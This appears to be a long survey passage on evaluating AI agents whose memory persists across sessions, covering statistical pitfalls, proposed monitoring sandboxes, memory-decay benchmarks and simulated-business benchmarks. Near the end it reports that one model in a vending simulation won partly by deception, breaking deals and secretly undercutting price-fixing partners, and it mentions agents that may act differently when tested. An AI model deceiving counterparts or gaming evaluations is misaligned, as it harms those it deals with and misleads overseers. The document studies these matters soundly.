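$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + 2\rho + 2\rho^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

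If the sessions were independent, the variance of the average would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the run gives as much information about the average as $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent sessions. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $n = 100$, that is about five sessions. An observed success rate of 90% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 3 under the usual formula. An effect that the usual formula put four standard errors from zero would be less than one standard error away. To learn as much as from 100 independent sessions, an evaluator would have to watch this agent for 1,900 sessions, which at one a day would take more than five years. If the agent's success rate drifted during that time, the data would only give the average of a changing quantity.

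The correlation of 0.9 is only an illustration, but dependence appears even in METR's data, where the runs share no memory. Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption of independent runs "certainly wrong". If it held, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs by one AI system on one task would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. METR describes the same pattern for GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs therefore add less information than the same number of independent runs would, and one of Nguyen and Fithian's models gives them less weight for this reason. The runs in METR's data agree because they share a task, whereas a persistent agent's sessions also share a history.

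### Changing conditions and missing comparisons

The world changes during a long run, so a score may rise for reasons unrelated to the agent. Bus delays might fall in July because schools are closed, and a newsletter agent's forecasts would then become more accurate even if its methods had not improved. Installing a new model partway through would make the scores even harder to interpret.

An evaluator needs a comparison run that shows how the same system would have done on the same job without its accumulated state. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison. Each of its tasks is a sequence of problems with a shared pattern that an agent can discover only by working through them. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores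 higher the fewer it uses, so learning the naming scheme early helps it score higher on later questions. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, making some of what the agent has learned false. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents keep relying on wrong early conclusions despite feedback that their answers were incorrect.

They define the gain on problem $t$ as

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

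where $r$ is the reward and the second term comes from the same system working on the same problem without any history. The difficulty of the problem affects both terms, so it largely cancels out. Gain and raw reward can give quite different impressions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept notes for itself, it got only 3.5% of the way from the score of a memoryless GPT-5.4 to the maximum. But it captured 18.2% of the improvement available over its own memoryless score. So the notes helped it a fair amount, even though it ended up barely ahead of another model that had none. Asawa and colleagues argue that nobody could build such a test by chaining tasks from existing benchmarks, since those tasks are independent by design and a strong model can do well on them without learning anything along the way.

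A positive gain alone does not prove lasting learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the improvement should survive delay and interference, remain open to revision when the world changes, and carry over to new kinds of task.

Agents in ordinary use almost never have a comparison run. An operator could give the same jobs to a copy with an empty memory and block its actions from taking effect, but would first have to decide what the copy may see. If it can read the code the original agent has spent three months writing, the comparison measures only the value of the notes in the original's memory, but without that code the copy is no longer doing the same job.

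### Credit for delayed results

Even a good comparison run does not show which early act caused a late result. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards, call this the credit assignment problem. In the newsletter example, the answer in issue 30 depended on both the better measure adopted in week 12 and the raw figures kept since week 1. If an evaluator removes either one and reruns the rest, the answer disappears, so each seems to deserve all the credit. But if the agent has stored the same fact in two places, removing just one copy changes nothing, so neither copy seems to matter.

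Reruns also take a lot of computation. An evaluator would need 12,250 extra sessions to alter each session of a 50-session run in turn and repeat everything after it ten times. Outside a simulation, most reruns are impossible because customers and colleagues can't repeat the original interactions. A log of what the agent read before each action narrows the list of possible causes, though an agent may read a note that has no effect on what it does next.

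A study can also end before the effects of an agent's decisions appear. An agent that skips its software tests in week 3 will look faster until a bug appears in week 9, so a four-week evaluation would score it higher for skipping them.

### Chaos and attractors

More runs and better records would reduce most of these problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues use ideas from dynamical systems theory to describe two obstacles that might remain.

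One is sensitivity to small differences. To forecast an agent's behaviour, one has to assume that nearly identical states and inputs lead to nearly identical behaviour later. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If two states begin a distance $\delta_0$ apart, their distance after $t$ sessions is roughly

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$, called the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. If the distance doubles every session, a difference of one part in a thousand becomes as large as the state itself in about ten sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only another ten. Long-range weather forecasts fail for this reason even though the equations are well understood.

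Pacchiardi and colleagues think agents with memory could behave chaotically, because the operations that decide what to store and retrieve are complicated and non-linear. Randomness in a model's outputs wouldn't prevent this, since random systems can also amplify small differences. Users might steady an agent by correcting it, or they might make it less stable. It is less clear how much chaos in the agent's state would matter in practice. Two agents' notes could differ in every sentence while both agents keep the same promises and refuse the same requests. The differences would be worrying if they also grew in the behavioural profile or in the facts the work depends on.

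The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, which are regions of its state space that it moves towards and tends not to leave. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin. A Hopfield network, an early type of neural network, stores each memory as an attractor, and we can't learn anything about the other basins from runs that begin in one of them. In an agent with memory files, the suspected cause of attractors is self-reinforcement, because what the agent has stored affects what it retrieves and therefore what it stores next. The newsletter that drifted towards ever longer profiles of drivers would be an example.

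A clean test can't rule out bad attractors or chaos. One run that settles into bad behaviour proves that a bad attractor exists, but proving that there are none requires covering every state the agent could reach. One pair of diverging runs can demonstrate chaos, provided both use the same random choices, but smooth behaviour in the tested region is little evidence of smooth behaviour elsewhere. If 300 independent simulated runs all end well, the true rate of bad endings could still be as high as about 1%, because at that rate all 300 would end well about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). Among a million deployed agents, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 bad endings. Even this limit holds only if the simulated users resemble real ones. An attacker would look for inputs that no ordinary user would try, and the resulting behaviour could last long after the attack ended.

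So far this is an argument by analogy. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments of their own, and they say it is an empirical question how common and severe these obstacles are in any given system.

### Sandboxes, monitors and predictable updates

The main proposal is a trajectory elicitation sandbox, a controlled environment in which many copies of a learning system run through long histories in parallel. Evaluators could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system's outputs, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they would test each copy's capabilities and propensities with learning switched off, so that the tests leave no trace in its memory. Running a hundred copies with separate histories would also avoid much of the sample-size problem, because it would provide a hundred independent runs instead of one. However, a system might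 still behave differently if it detected that it was being tested.

The sandbox records would then provide training data for predictive monitors. A monitor would use an agent's current state and some likely future inputs to forecast the agent's later profile and estimate the forecast's uncertainty. It would also send an alert if the agent became harder to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one working precedent, a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes within a single session as evidence accumulates in its context window. Forecasting across sessions, with a memory store that keeps changing, is still only a proposal.

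They also want developers to choose update rules that make forecasting easier. When any two states receive the same inputs, a contractive rule shrinks the distance between them to at most $c$ times its previous value at each update, with $c < 1$. If $c = 0.9$, no more than about 0.5% of an initial difference remains after 50 updates. This makes behaviour predictable, but it would also erase a promise made in week 2 as thoroughly as it erases noise, since both are differences in the agent's state. Developers might avoid this by making only the agent's general tendencies contractive and keeping facts and commitments in a separate store.

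Other designs would stop an agent from learning beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable, or would pause or reverse its learning when a monitor raised an alarm. Reversing a month of learning could throw away a month of useful work. The agent's built-in aims matter too. An agent that seeks novelty visits states that testers would otherwise miss, but it is more sensitive to small differences. One that avoids surprise is steadier but may get stuck in an attractor. Adopting any of these measures would be voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect market pressure and concern for reputation to persuade only some developers.

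Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that existing output filters are not enough. Developers calibrate their monitoring tools on the released version, so these may flag things the system has since learned to do properly and miss new kinds of failure. Researchers in traditional online learning can test a system thoroughly after each learning step, but that is impractical when every user's copy learns separately and can attempt almost any task. Developers also already explore possible behaviours by retraining models and deliberately trying to provoke failures. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but reply that these methods ignore what a particular deployed system is likely to experience.

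The most serious objection is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both chaos and multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that this may be true and say that only experiments of the kind they propose could confirm or contradict it. This is fair, but their own argument about clean tests implies that such experiments could much more easily show that a system has these problems than that it lacks them.

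## Experiments on memory across dozens or hundreds of sessions

The sandbox that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose would track an agent's general tendencies through many long histories. Most existing experiments test something narrower, such as whether an agent in session 50 can still use a fact that the user mentioned in session 4. These tests are much easier to score than the coherence of a year's work because the experimenter knows the right answer in advance.

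Early benchmarks followed the format of LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both from 2024, in which a model answers questions about a record of many past conversations. An average LoCoMo history has about 9,000 tokens and a LongMemEval history about 115,000, so either would now fit into a large context window. Both benchmarks test memory at a single point in time, so they can't show whether it is getting worse. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo do poorly when they have to act on what they remember.

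### Four kinds of decline

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, which tests the same memory repeatedly as its history grows to 50 or even 200 sessions. "Aging" means an agent's loss of reliability after release, which Zhu and colleagues divide into four kinds.

Compression loses information when memories are written. A summary may drop a budget figure or a software version, and each later rewrite can drop more, including standing rules. Interference can occur even when the fact is still in the store, because similar entries accumulate and the agent retrieves the wrong one, such as a cousin's membership number instead of the user's.

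Revision problems arise when facts change, as when a user moves to a new office and the agent gives the old address. They are harder when they involve derived state, a value the agent must work out from a history of changes, such as how many offices the user has had. Maintenance problems come from operations on the agent itself, such as replacing the model that manages its notes. Compression and interference get worse as the history grows, whereas revision and maintenance problems follow particular events.

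### Generated timelines

The histories are synthetic. A program takes everyday conversations between a user and an assistant, on themes such as budgeting or software planning, and inserts short exchanges that state facts. In session 1 of one timeline, the user asks for help booking a study room and mentions that their library membership number is 46912. Twelve exchanges in later sessions give other people's numbers, and some other exchanges discuss the library without giving any number.

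The program keeps these facts in a graph that records the session where each one appears and how the facts are related. Links join successive versions of a value, such as the user's current coworking space, or facts that an agent must combine to answer a question. For example, to say where the developer of the user's budgeting app has its headquarters, an agent must combine the app's name from session 0, the developer's name from session 1 and the developer's city from session 2. A parallel chain about someone else's investment app supplies a plausible wrong answer. Because the graph is dated, the program can work out the right answer for any session.

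The memory then changes according to the rule

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$$

where $M_t$ is the memory at session $t$, $H_t$ is the session's dialogue, $U$ is the memory system's method of writing, and $\theta$ is its settings, including the model that does the writing. Unlike the update rule of Pacchiardi and colleagues, this one has no place for the agent's own output or the feedback it gets, because $H_t$ is a script with both sides of the conversation already filled in. An agent that gives a wrong answer at session 20 faces no consequences at session 21. AgingBench can therefore measure how a memory decays under a fixed stream of text, but not how an agent's mistakes feed into its later work. Zhu and colleagues also say that someone still needs to check the four kinds of decline against records from deployed agents.

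At chosen sessions, called checkpoints, the experimenters freeze the agent's memory and give the agent a set of probes, which are test questions or tasks. Most of the probes here ask for a name or a number. A program compares each answer with the answer key, ignoring capitals and punctuation and allowing at most two extra words, so no second model is needed as a judge. The questions are fair on the whole. A stronger model with the entire history in its context window answered 99% of them correctly, and a review flagged 3.7% of the items as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

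### Ten memory systems compared

The study covers six scenarios, ten memory systems and six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, in over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. In the main experiments, most combinations of memory system and model went through 18 timelines of 50 sessions, with ten checkpoints from session 8 onwards. The same model wrote the memory and answered from it. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna:

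| Memory system | What it does | Facts missing at session 50 | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Saves every exchange and searches them | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS | Sorts exchanges into pages, topics and a user profile | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| SimpleMem | Extracts short facts and searches them | 0% | 11 points | 9% |
| Self-managed | Adds, edits and deletes notes after each session | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
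| Summarize | Rewrites one summary after each session | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Consolidating | Keeps the latest session and summarises the rest | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts but often return outdated ones. MemoryOS still had every fact in its store at session 50, yet it gave an outdated value for 85% of the details that had changed. Search retrieves text that resembles the question, and an old address resembles it as closely as a new one. The Consolidating system rarely gave an outdated value but had lost almost all the facts that never changed.

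The design of the timelines explains part of this contrast. The user states each lasting fact once, in the first eight sessions, but a changing detail has 24 versions in 50 sessions, or about one every two sessions. The current version has therefore usually come up very recently, which suits a system that keeps the latest session word for word. The two summarising systems also had to fit their memory into 2% of the history's length, or about 1,800 words by the end. That is tight, though the block of user facts in Cloudflare's example is even smaller.

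Zhu and colleagues correctly conclude that no system is best against every kind of decline, but this understates how well the notebook that the model manages for itself can work. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the notebook lost 1% of the facts, its score fell 3 points through interference, and it gave outdated answers 4% of the time. With the much older GPT-4o-mini, it lost 76% of the facts. Models seem to have become a lot better at deciding what to write down. Plain retrieval gained less from a better model, because the model can't use a passage that the search never returns. At session 50, accuracy on the lasting facts was 58% with GPT-4o-mini and 69% with Haiku 5.5 for plain retrieval, compared with 19% and 92% for the notebook.

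Haiku 5.5 scored highest, at 97%, with the complete history in its context window and no memory system. A 50-session history is only about 122,000 tokens, and a 200-session history is about 444,000. These experiments therefore show how memory systems fail at lengths where a good current model may not need one. An agent that works every day for a year would need one.

Users may find interference hard to notice, because under plain retrieval GPT-4o-mini rarely said it didn't know an answer and increasingly gave another person's value as similar entries built up. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to reply with only a name or number probably encouraged this.

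### Values that depend on a whole history

Results for derived state are worse, and a larger context window doesn't help much. In runs of 200 sessions, Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Luna for the current version of a detail and how many versions there had been. The model either searched a store of every exchange or had the full history in its context window.

| Versions in the history | Current value, by search | Number of versions, by search | Current value, full history | Number of versions, full history |
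|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 69% | 94% | 92% |
| 10 | 96% | 46% | 97% | 61% |
| 20 | 53% | 0% | 94% | 17% |
| 30 | 32% | 0% | 83% | 6% |

Search fails once there are more versions than one search returns. With the full history, the model usually gave the latest value but couldn't count the changes reliably. This matters for accumulated work because a newsletter agent, for example, would need such a count to tell readers how often the bus company has revised its timetable.

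The full-history figures come from only 12 timelines, and the model ran at low reasoning effort and could not run code. An agent that could run a short script over its own logs might count accurately. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such values in an explicit, structured form and updating them whenever something changes, so that the agent can look them up instead of having to recall them.

### Locating the fault

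To find which part of an agent needs repair when it gives a wrong answer, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions. In the baseline, P1, the agent uses its own memory and search. In P2, a perfect search returns every relevant item from the memory the agent wrote. In P3, the agent receives the relevant passages of the original history, which bypasses both its memory writing and its search. P2 and P3 include the competing values without labels, so the agent still has to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

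Suppose, purely for illustration, that accuracy is 0.5 in P1, 0.7 in P2 and 0.9 in P3. Then

$$\text{read error} = P2 - P1 = 0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$$

$$\text{write error} = P3 - P2 = 0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$$

$$\text{use error} = 1 - P3 = 1 - 0.9 = 0.1$$

The three errors add up to 0.5, the agent's total error rate in the baseline. A perfect search would remove 0.2 of that, or two fifths of the mistakes. Of the rest, the write error occurs because the store lacks something the history contained, and the use error is what the agent gets wrong even when it has the evidence.

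Zhu and colleagues treat this as a guide to the likely fault, not an exact division of causes. The measured use error is also a lower bound, because P3 supplies clean evidence. When they mixed the same passages into the material the agent had been reading, the use error at session 50 rose from 2% to 20% for Mem0, a system that extracts facts from conversations. Systems that put their whole memory into the prompt have no search for P2 to replace, so the researchers skip P2 and check whether the right answer appears anywhere in the memory text.

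One question shows why it is useful to distinguish failed searches from faulty memories. The user's budgeting app worked with ZephyrBank, and a finance app owned by someone called Alex worked with StarlingBank. Asked about the user's app at session 50, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. A perfect search corrected the answer for three of them. Naive RAG, for example, had found both banks but not the exchanges that connected StarlingBank to Alex's app. The other three had stored faulty memories. Mem0 had stored that "it" integrates with StarlingBank without recording what "it" was, and had stored nothing that connected ZephyrBank to the user's app, so a better search could not have corrected its answer. The self-managed notebook, the only system to answer correctly, had recorded who owned each app.

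Facts can also disappear for mundane reasons. In another timeline, the user mentioned a favourite cosmetics brand once, in session 4. One summary kept the brand for 30 sessions, but as the summary grew, the line mentioning it moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. The system then removed that line when it cut the end of the summary to meet its word limit. A notebook that GPT-4o-mini maintained lost the same fact when a single update deleted 86 notes and left five.

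### Replacing the model halfway through

To measure maintenance, Zhu and colleagues replaced the memory-writing model at session 30 and compared the result with a run that kept the original model. The same model answered the questions in both runs. The replacement hardly affected the stores that agents search, but memories that a model rewrites came to depend on how the new model wrote them. When GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-4o-mini as the writer of a notebook, 21 percentage points more of the early facts survived to session 50 than without the replacement. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-6 Luna, 18 points fewer survived.

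Switching to a newer model can make an agent's memory less reliable. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a Consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5, the share of early facts that survived was 64 percentage points lower than if Haiku 4.5 had stayed. This is probably because Haiku 5.5 generally loses more from this type of memory. Used alone, it lost 88% of the facts, compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5. Results also varied widely between timelines. For the Summarize system, replacing GPT-6 Luna with GPT-4o-mini lowered retention by an average of 24 points, with a standard deviation of 50.

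An ordinary upgrade changes both the model that writes the memory and the model that reads it. Goyal and Ray studied only the change in the reading model, though they also tested changes to the embedding model, which an upgrade may also replace. The embedding model turns text into the numbers that a search compares. An operator therefore can't infer the effect of a full upgrade from either study alone. It would be safer to save a copy of the memory before upgrading and run the same probes on the agent before and after.

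### When memory makes an agent worse

An agent with a bad memory may do worse than one with no memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 streams of 160 tasks in which the right tool for a job changed without notice. During the phase when the old choices were wrong, a system that only added to its memory succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for a system without memory. In a similar test with changing user preferences, the system that only added to its memory succeeded on 13.8% of tasks, compared with 83.7% for the one without memory.

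Their explanation is a simple inequality. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the agent sees an outdated item, $\eta$ the probability that it then follows it, and $b$ the benefit from the items that are still correct. Memory does harm when

$$\xi\eta > b$$

For example, an agent that saw outdated advice 80% of the time and followed it half of those times would lose 40 points. The rest of its memory would have to add more than 40 points for memory to help overall.

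Zhou and colleagues propose a remedy, also called TEPA, that groups memories by subject. When enough new evidence contradicts an item, TEPA moves it to an archive that ordinary searches don't reach. TEPA raised success in the first test to 95.0%, but on the preference test it did no better overall than having no memory. The preference test could therefore show harm from memory but hardly any benefit.

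In those tests, Zhou and colleagues used fixed programs instead of a language model to make the choices, which isolates the effect of the memory but doesn't show how often a real agent would follow outdated advice. In their one test with a language model, it answered 58.3% of questions about changed facts correctly when the memory kept every version, and 89.0% when new facts replaced old ones. They did not test the model without a memory. On a much longer version of the test, TEPA scored zero and the memory that kept everything scored 35%. These results are good evidence that outdated memories should lose their influence, but only weak evidence that language-model agents do worse with a memory that is never pruned than with no memory.

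In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write general lessons from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without memory. When it revised the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 53% by the tenth round. When it wrote them from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%. The information was the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

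The fall from 100% exaggerates the harm somewhat, because the experimenters had picked puzzles that the model had solved. Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger test, with ten attempts at each of 33 puzzles. The average success rate was 58.5% without memory and fell to 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting, even though the model had studied correct answers. The lessons failed partly because the model merged different types of puzzle, and partly because it left out the conditions under which a rule applied.

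More capable agents with full control over their own memory also improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above its starting score. In both cases, a short trial would have shown only the improvement. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the original episodes was usually a safer default, though an agent can't store and reread everything forever.

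Deleting a faulty rule from an agent's memory may not undo its effects. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe "error reproduction", in which a faulty rule shapes an agent's actions and the agent may then derive the same rule again from the record of those actions. Their data show associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account but don't prove it. Their design keeps the records, writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. It had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

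Memory did the most harm to the weakest of Wang and colleagues' three models. On a set of simulated household tasks, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 29.3% of the time without memory and 7.2% with ExpeL, a method that stores general rules. ExpeL raised the other two models' success rates on those tasks from around 70% to around 90% or more. Memory helped more often than it hurt in the paper's results, so the title is too sweeping.

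### From recalling a fact to acting on it

Most of AgingBench's probes are direct questions, such as who the user's current nutritionist is. In ordinary use, someone is more likely to ask the agent to draft an email to the nutritionist and expect it to supply the name. Zhu and colleagues reworded some of the probes as tasks of this kind, and accuracy fell across the memory systems they tested. A direct question specifies the fact needed, which makes it easier to search for, whereas in a task the agent first has to recognise that it needs to look something up.

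These failures were easy to miss because most of the wrong replies were well-formed drafts that left out the name, used a placeholder or gave someone else's name. The agent asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of them. Scores on direct questions are therefore probably an upper limit on how reliable the same memory would be in use.

An agent may also have the right fact and not use it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that can state a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured this gap with tasks in customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. In a typical sequence, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one session and may revise the amount in another, and the agent has to issue the refund in a later one. Without memory,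 the agents failed every task that depended on an earlier session.

In 55 cases where the facts had changed, the search returned the latest value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. A human check of 100 cases suggests that the true rate is somewhat higher, since the automatic scorer sometimes missed a value that the agent had reformatted. The search usually returned old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. Systems that overwrote old values did much better. Adding search to such a system made it worse, because the search brought the old values back.

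Summaries also did well in this test, with success rates of 70% to 100% on changed facts, which seems to contradict their heavy losses in AgingBench. The results probably differ because of test length. Mishra and Mishra used only four to six sessions, so their summaries were rewritten only a few times and had little to leave out. A developer who tests memory systems over only five sessions could easily choose one that fails by session 50.

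### Sessions that depend on each other

He et al. built MemoryArena to test connected work instead of single facts. Each of its 701 tasks is split into 2 to 16 sessions, and later sessions can't be completed properly without results from earlier ones. In a shopping task, the agent buys six products that must be compatible, such as a television, a stand that fits it and a suitable wall mount. In a travel task, people join a group one at a time with requests like a hotel rated higher than Rebecca's. Other tasks add conditions to a web search step by step or follow a chain of proofs from a research paper.

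Agents often completed parts of a task but rarely the whole. With the full history in its window, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 79% of the purchases correctly but completed only 13% of the sets. If each of six purchases had an independent 79% chance of success, about 24% of the sets would be complete ($0.79^6 \approx 0.24$). The actual rate may be lower because later purchases depend on earlier ones, which makes them harder. On travel tasks, the same agent satisfied 89% of the individual constraints but completed no group trips.

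Adding a memory system helped on some tasks and hurt on others. GPT-5-mini made 58% of its purchases correctly with the full history, but between 27% and 50% with five external memory systems, which shorten or rearrange that history. On web searches, where the records often exceed 120,000 tokens, its success rate rose from 6% with the full history to 28% with a simple keyword search over past sessions. External memory was thus most useful when the history was too long for the model to handle well.

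He et al. simulated near-perfect memory by giving agents the correct results of all earlier sessions, with short descriptions of how to reach them. Success on the maths tasks rose from 26% to 42%, but success on shopping rose by less than two percentage points. In the travel tasks, agents with the full history met 48% of the constraints that didn't depend on anything earlier, but only 15% of those at the end of a four-link chain of dependencies. The agents had the information throughout, so the difficulty lay in reasoning about how it fitted together.

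The models in these tests are now well behind the best, so current agents would probably score higher. A weak model can also hide differences between memory systems. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the travel tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, agents satisfied between 2.6% and 4.0% of the constraints, whichever type of memory they used.

MemoryArena comes closer than AgingBench to testing whether results accumulate, because later proofs use earlier ones. But the designers chose every subtask and its order, and each has a right answer, so the agent never has to decide what to work on next or whether a line of work is still worth pursuing. An agent with an excellent memory can still be bad at these decisions. For example, the newsletter agent that drifted into profiles of bus drivers might have remembered the group's original question, every delay since week 1 and every promise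 to readers, and still written issue 30 about cafés.

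## Experiments with simulated businesses run for hundreds of days

In a simulated business, unlike in MemoryArena, the agent decides for itself what to do next. Researchers give it some money, a set of tools and a goal, usually to finish with as much money as possible. A program then simulates months or years of market activity.

A business is a useful test because early choices limit later ones. An agent that spends its money on stock nobody wants can't buy better stock the next month. Results also come late. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a batch of 40 accessories that costs ¥2,447 on the day the agent orders it and brings in no usable cash until day 16. By then the agent has made many other decisions and may struggle to tell which of them worked. The closing balance also sums up the run in one number, so nobody has to grade thousands of separate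 actions. Researchers often treat that number as a measure of "long-term coherence", a much bigger claim than that the agent made money.

### Vending-Bench

This line of work began in February 2025 with *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The agent looks up products, emails wholesalers and chooses what to order. A second AI agent, standing in for a human helper, stocks the machine, sets its prices and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines how many items customers buy.

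A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the model's context held only the latest 30,000 at any time. To keep track of anything older, the agent had a scratchpad and two kinds of database.

No single day's work is difficult. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who did the job once. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had runs that broke down, and few of those recovered. In one, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Five runs are too few to rank models with much confidence when their results vary this much.

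Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents failed because their context windows had filled up. For nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the window filled. The correlation was only 0.167, and they concluded that longer inputs could not fully explain the failures.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its window until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. But even a high correlation wouldn't show that full windows cause failure, since an agent that does little each day may take longer both to fill its window and to stop selling. The timing is better evidence that a full window was not necessary for failure and did not quickly lead to it. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Claude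 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled.

### One collapse, step by step

Sonnet's shortest run shows how a small mistake about a delivery can end a business. A wholesaler's confirmation gave an order's expected arrival date. On that date, the agent treated the goods as delivered, although they could still arrive later in the day. It told its helper to stock the machine, and the helper reported errors because the goods were not in storage. Waiting for the delivery email would have solved the problem.

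The agent then misread the limit of ten days without paying the fee as ten days without sales, so it expected the business to fail soon. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts, and three messages later it wrote to an executive team that didn't exist. At message 245 it announced that it was closing the business.

The simulation had no option to close the business, so the $2 fee continued. Because the agent had recorded the business as closed, it treated the fee as an unauthorised charge. At message 359 it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. The harness kept prompting it to continue, and at message 391 it refused because, it said, the business was dead. Twenty messages later it listed $24 as stolen and $476 as "under attack", and its last message, number 1,076, was blank.

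The $24 was twelve days of fees, and $476 is the lowest final net worth of any Sonnet run. GPT-4o averaged only $335, although it sold 258 items in a typical run. Measured by final balance, a complete collapse did better than a business that was still trading but losing money. This is probably because the simulated clock moves when the agent uses a tool, so the Sonnet agent stopped paying fees once it stopped working.

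### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs has since replaced the original test with a second version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new test covers a full simulated year, averages five runs per model, and adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries. The web summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, with a context limit of 69,000 tokens and tools for notes and reminders. The score is the final bank balance.

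In results from summer 2026, three models ran competing vending machines on the same San Francisco street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). This isn't comparable with Sonnet's 2025 average, which was about a fifth as large, because the newer test lasts longer and includes rivals. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy for a single machine could earn about $63,000 in a year.

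Opus 5 reached the highest balance partly by deception. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements, including price-fixing deals that it joined while secretly cutting its own prices. One condition for a coherent course of work is that later actions respect earlier commitments. Opus 5 failed this condition but pursued profit very consistently, and its balance doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of coherence.

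### Five benchmarks from 2026

Several research groups have built on Vending-Bench. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs a simulated start-up with eight employees and takes contracts from six clients. About a third of the clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts one of their contracts, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent has to identify these clients from its own failures and write their names down before the evidence leaves its context window.

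*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company with 26 groups of customers. The agent must infer how satisfied each group is from sales records and social media. At the start of each simulated week, the harness clears the agent's context window, keeping only the standing instructions and a memory file that the agent edits.

The other three simulate shops. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket with 96 products based on real grocery records. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online store that can list up to 50 of 98,843 real products, and the agent acts twice a day. Fan and colleagues let an agent run up to four online stores and bargain with 576 suppliers, about a quarter of them fraudulent.

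| Benchmark | Simulated time | What the agent keeps | Runs | Starting money | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YC-Bench | 1 year | Last 20 turns and a scratchpad | 12 models, 3 each | $200,000 | $1.27 million (Claude Opus 4.6, average) |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | A memory file; window cleared weekly | 16 models, 3 each | $1 million | $12.6 million (Claude Fable 5, best run) |
| MerchantBench | 365 days | Recent history or summaries, and saved memory | 8 models in 2 harnesses, 3 each | ¥3,000, including a deposit | ¥59,460 (Qwen3.7-Max, average) |
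| RetailBench | 180 days | Notes and memory entries | 7 models, best run of each | 30,000 | 24,351 (GPT-5.5, best run) |
| E-Commerce Bench | 365 days | Recent history and up to 20 notes | 18 models, 5 each | ¥100,000 | ¥1.43 million (GPT-5.6 Sol, average) |

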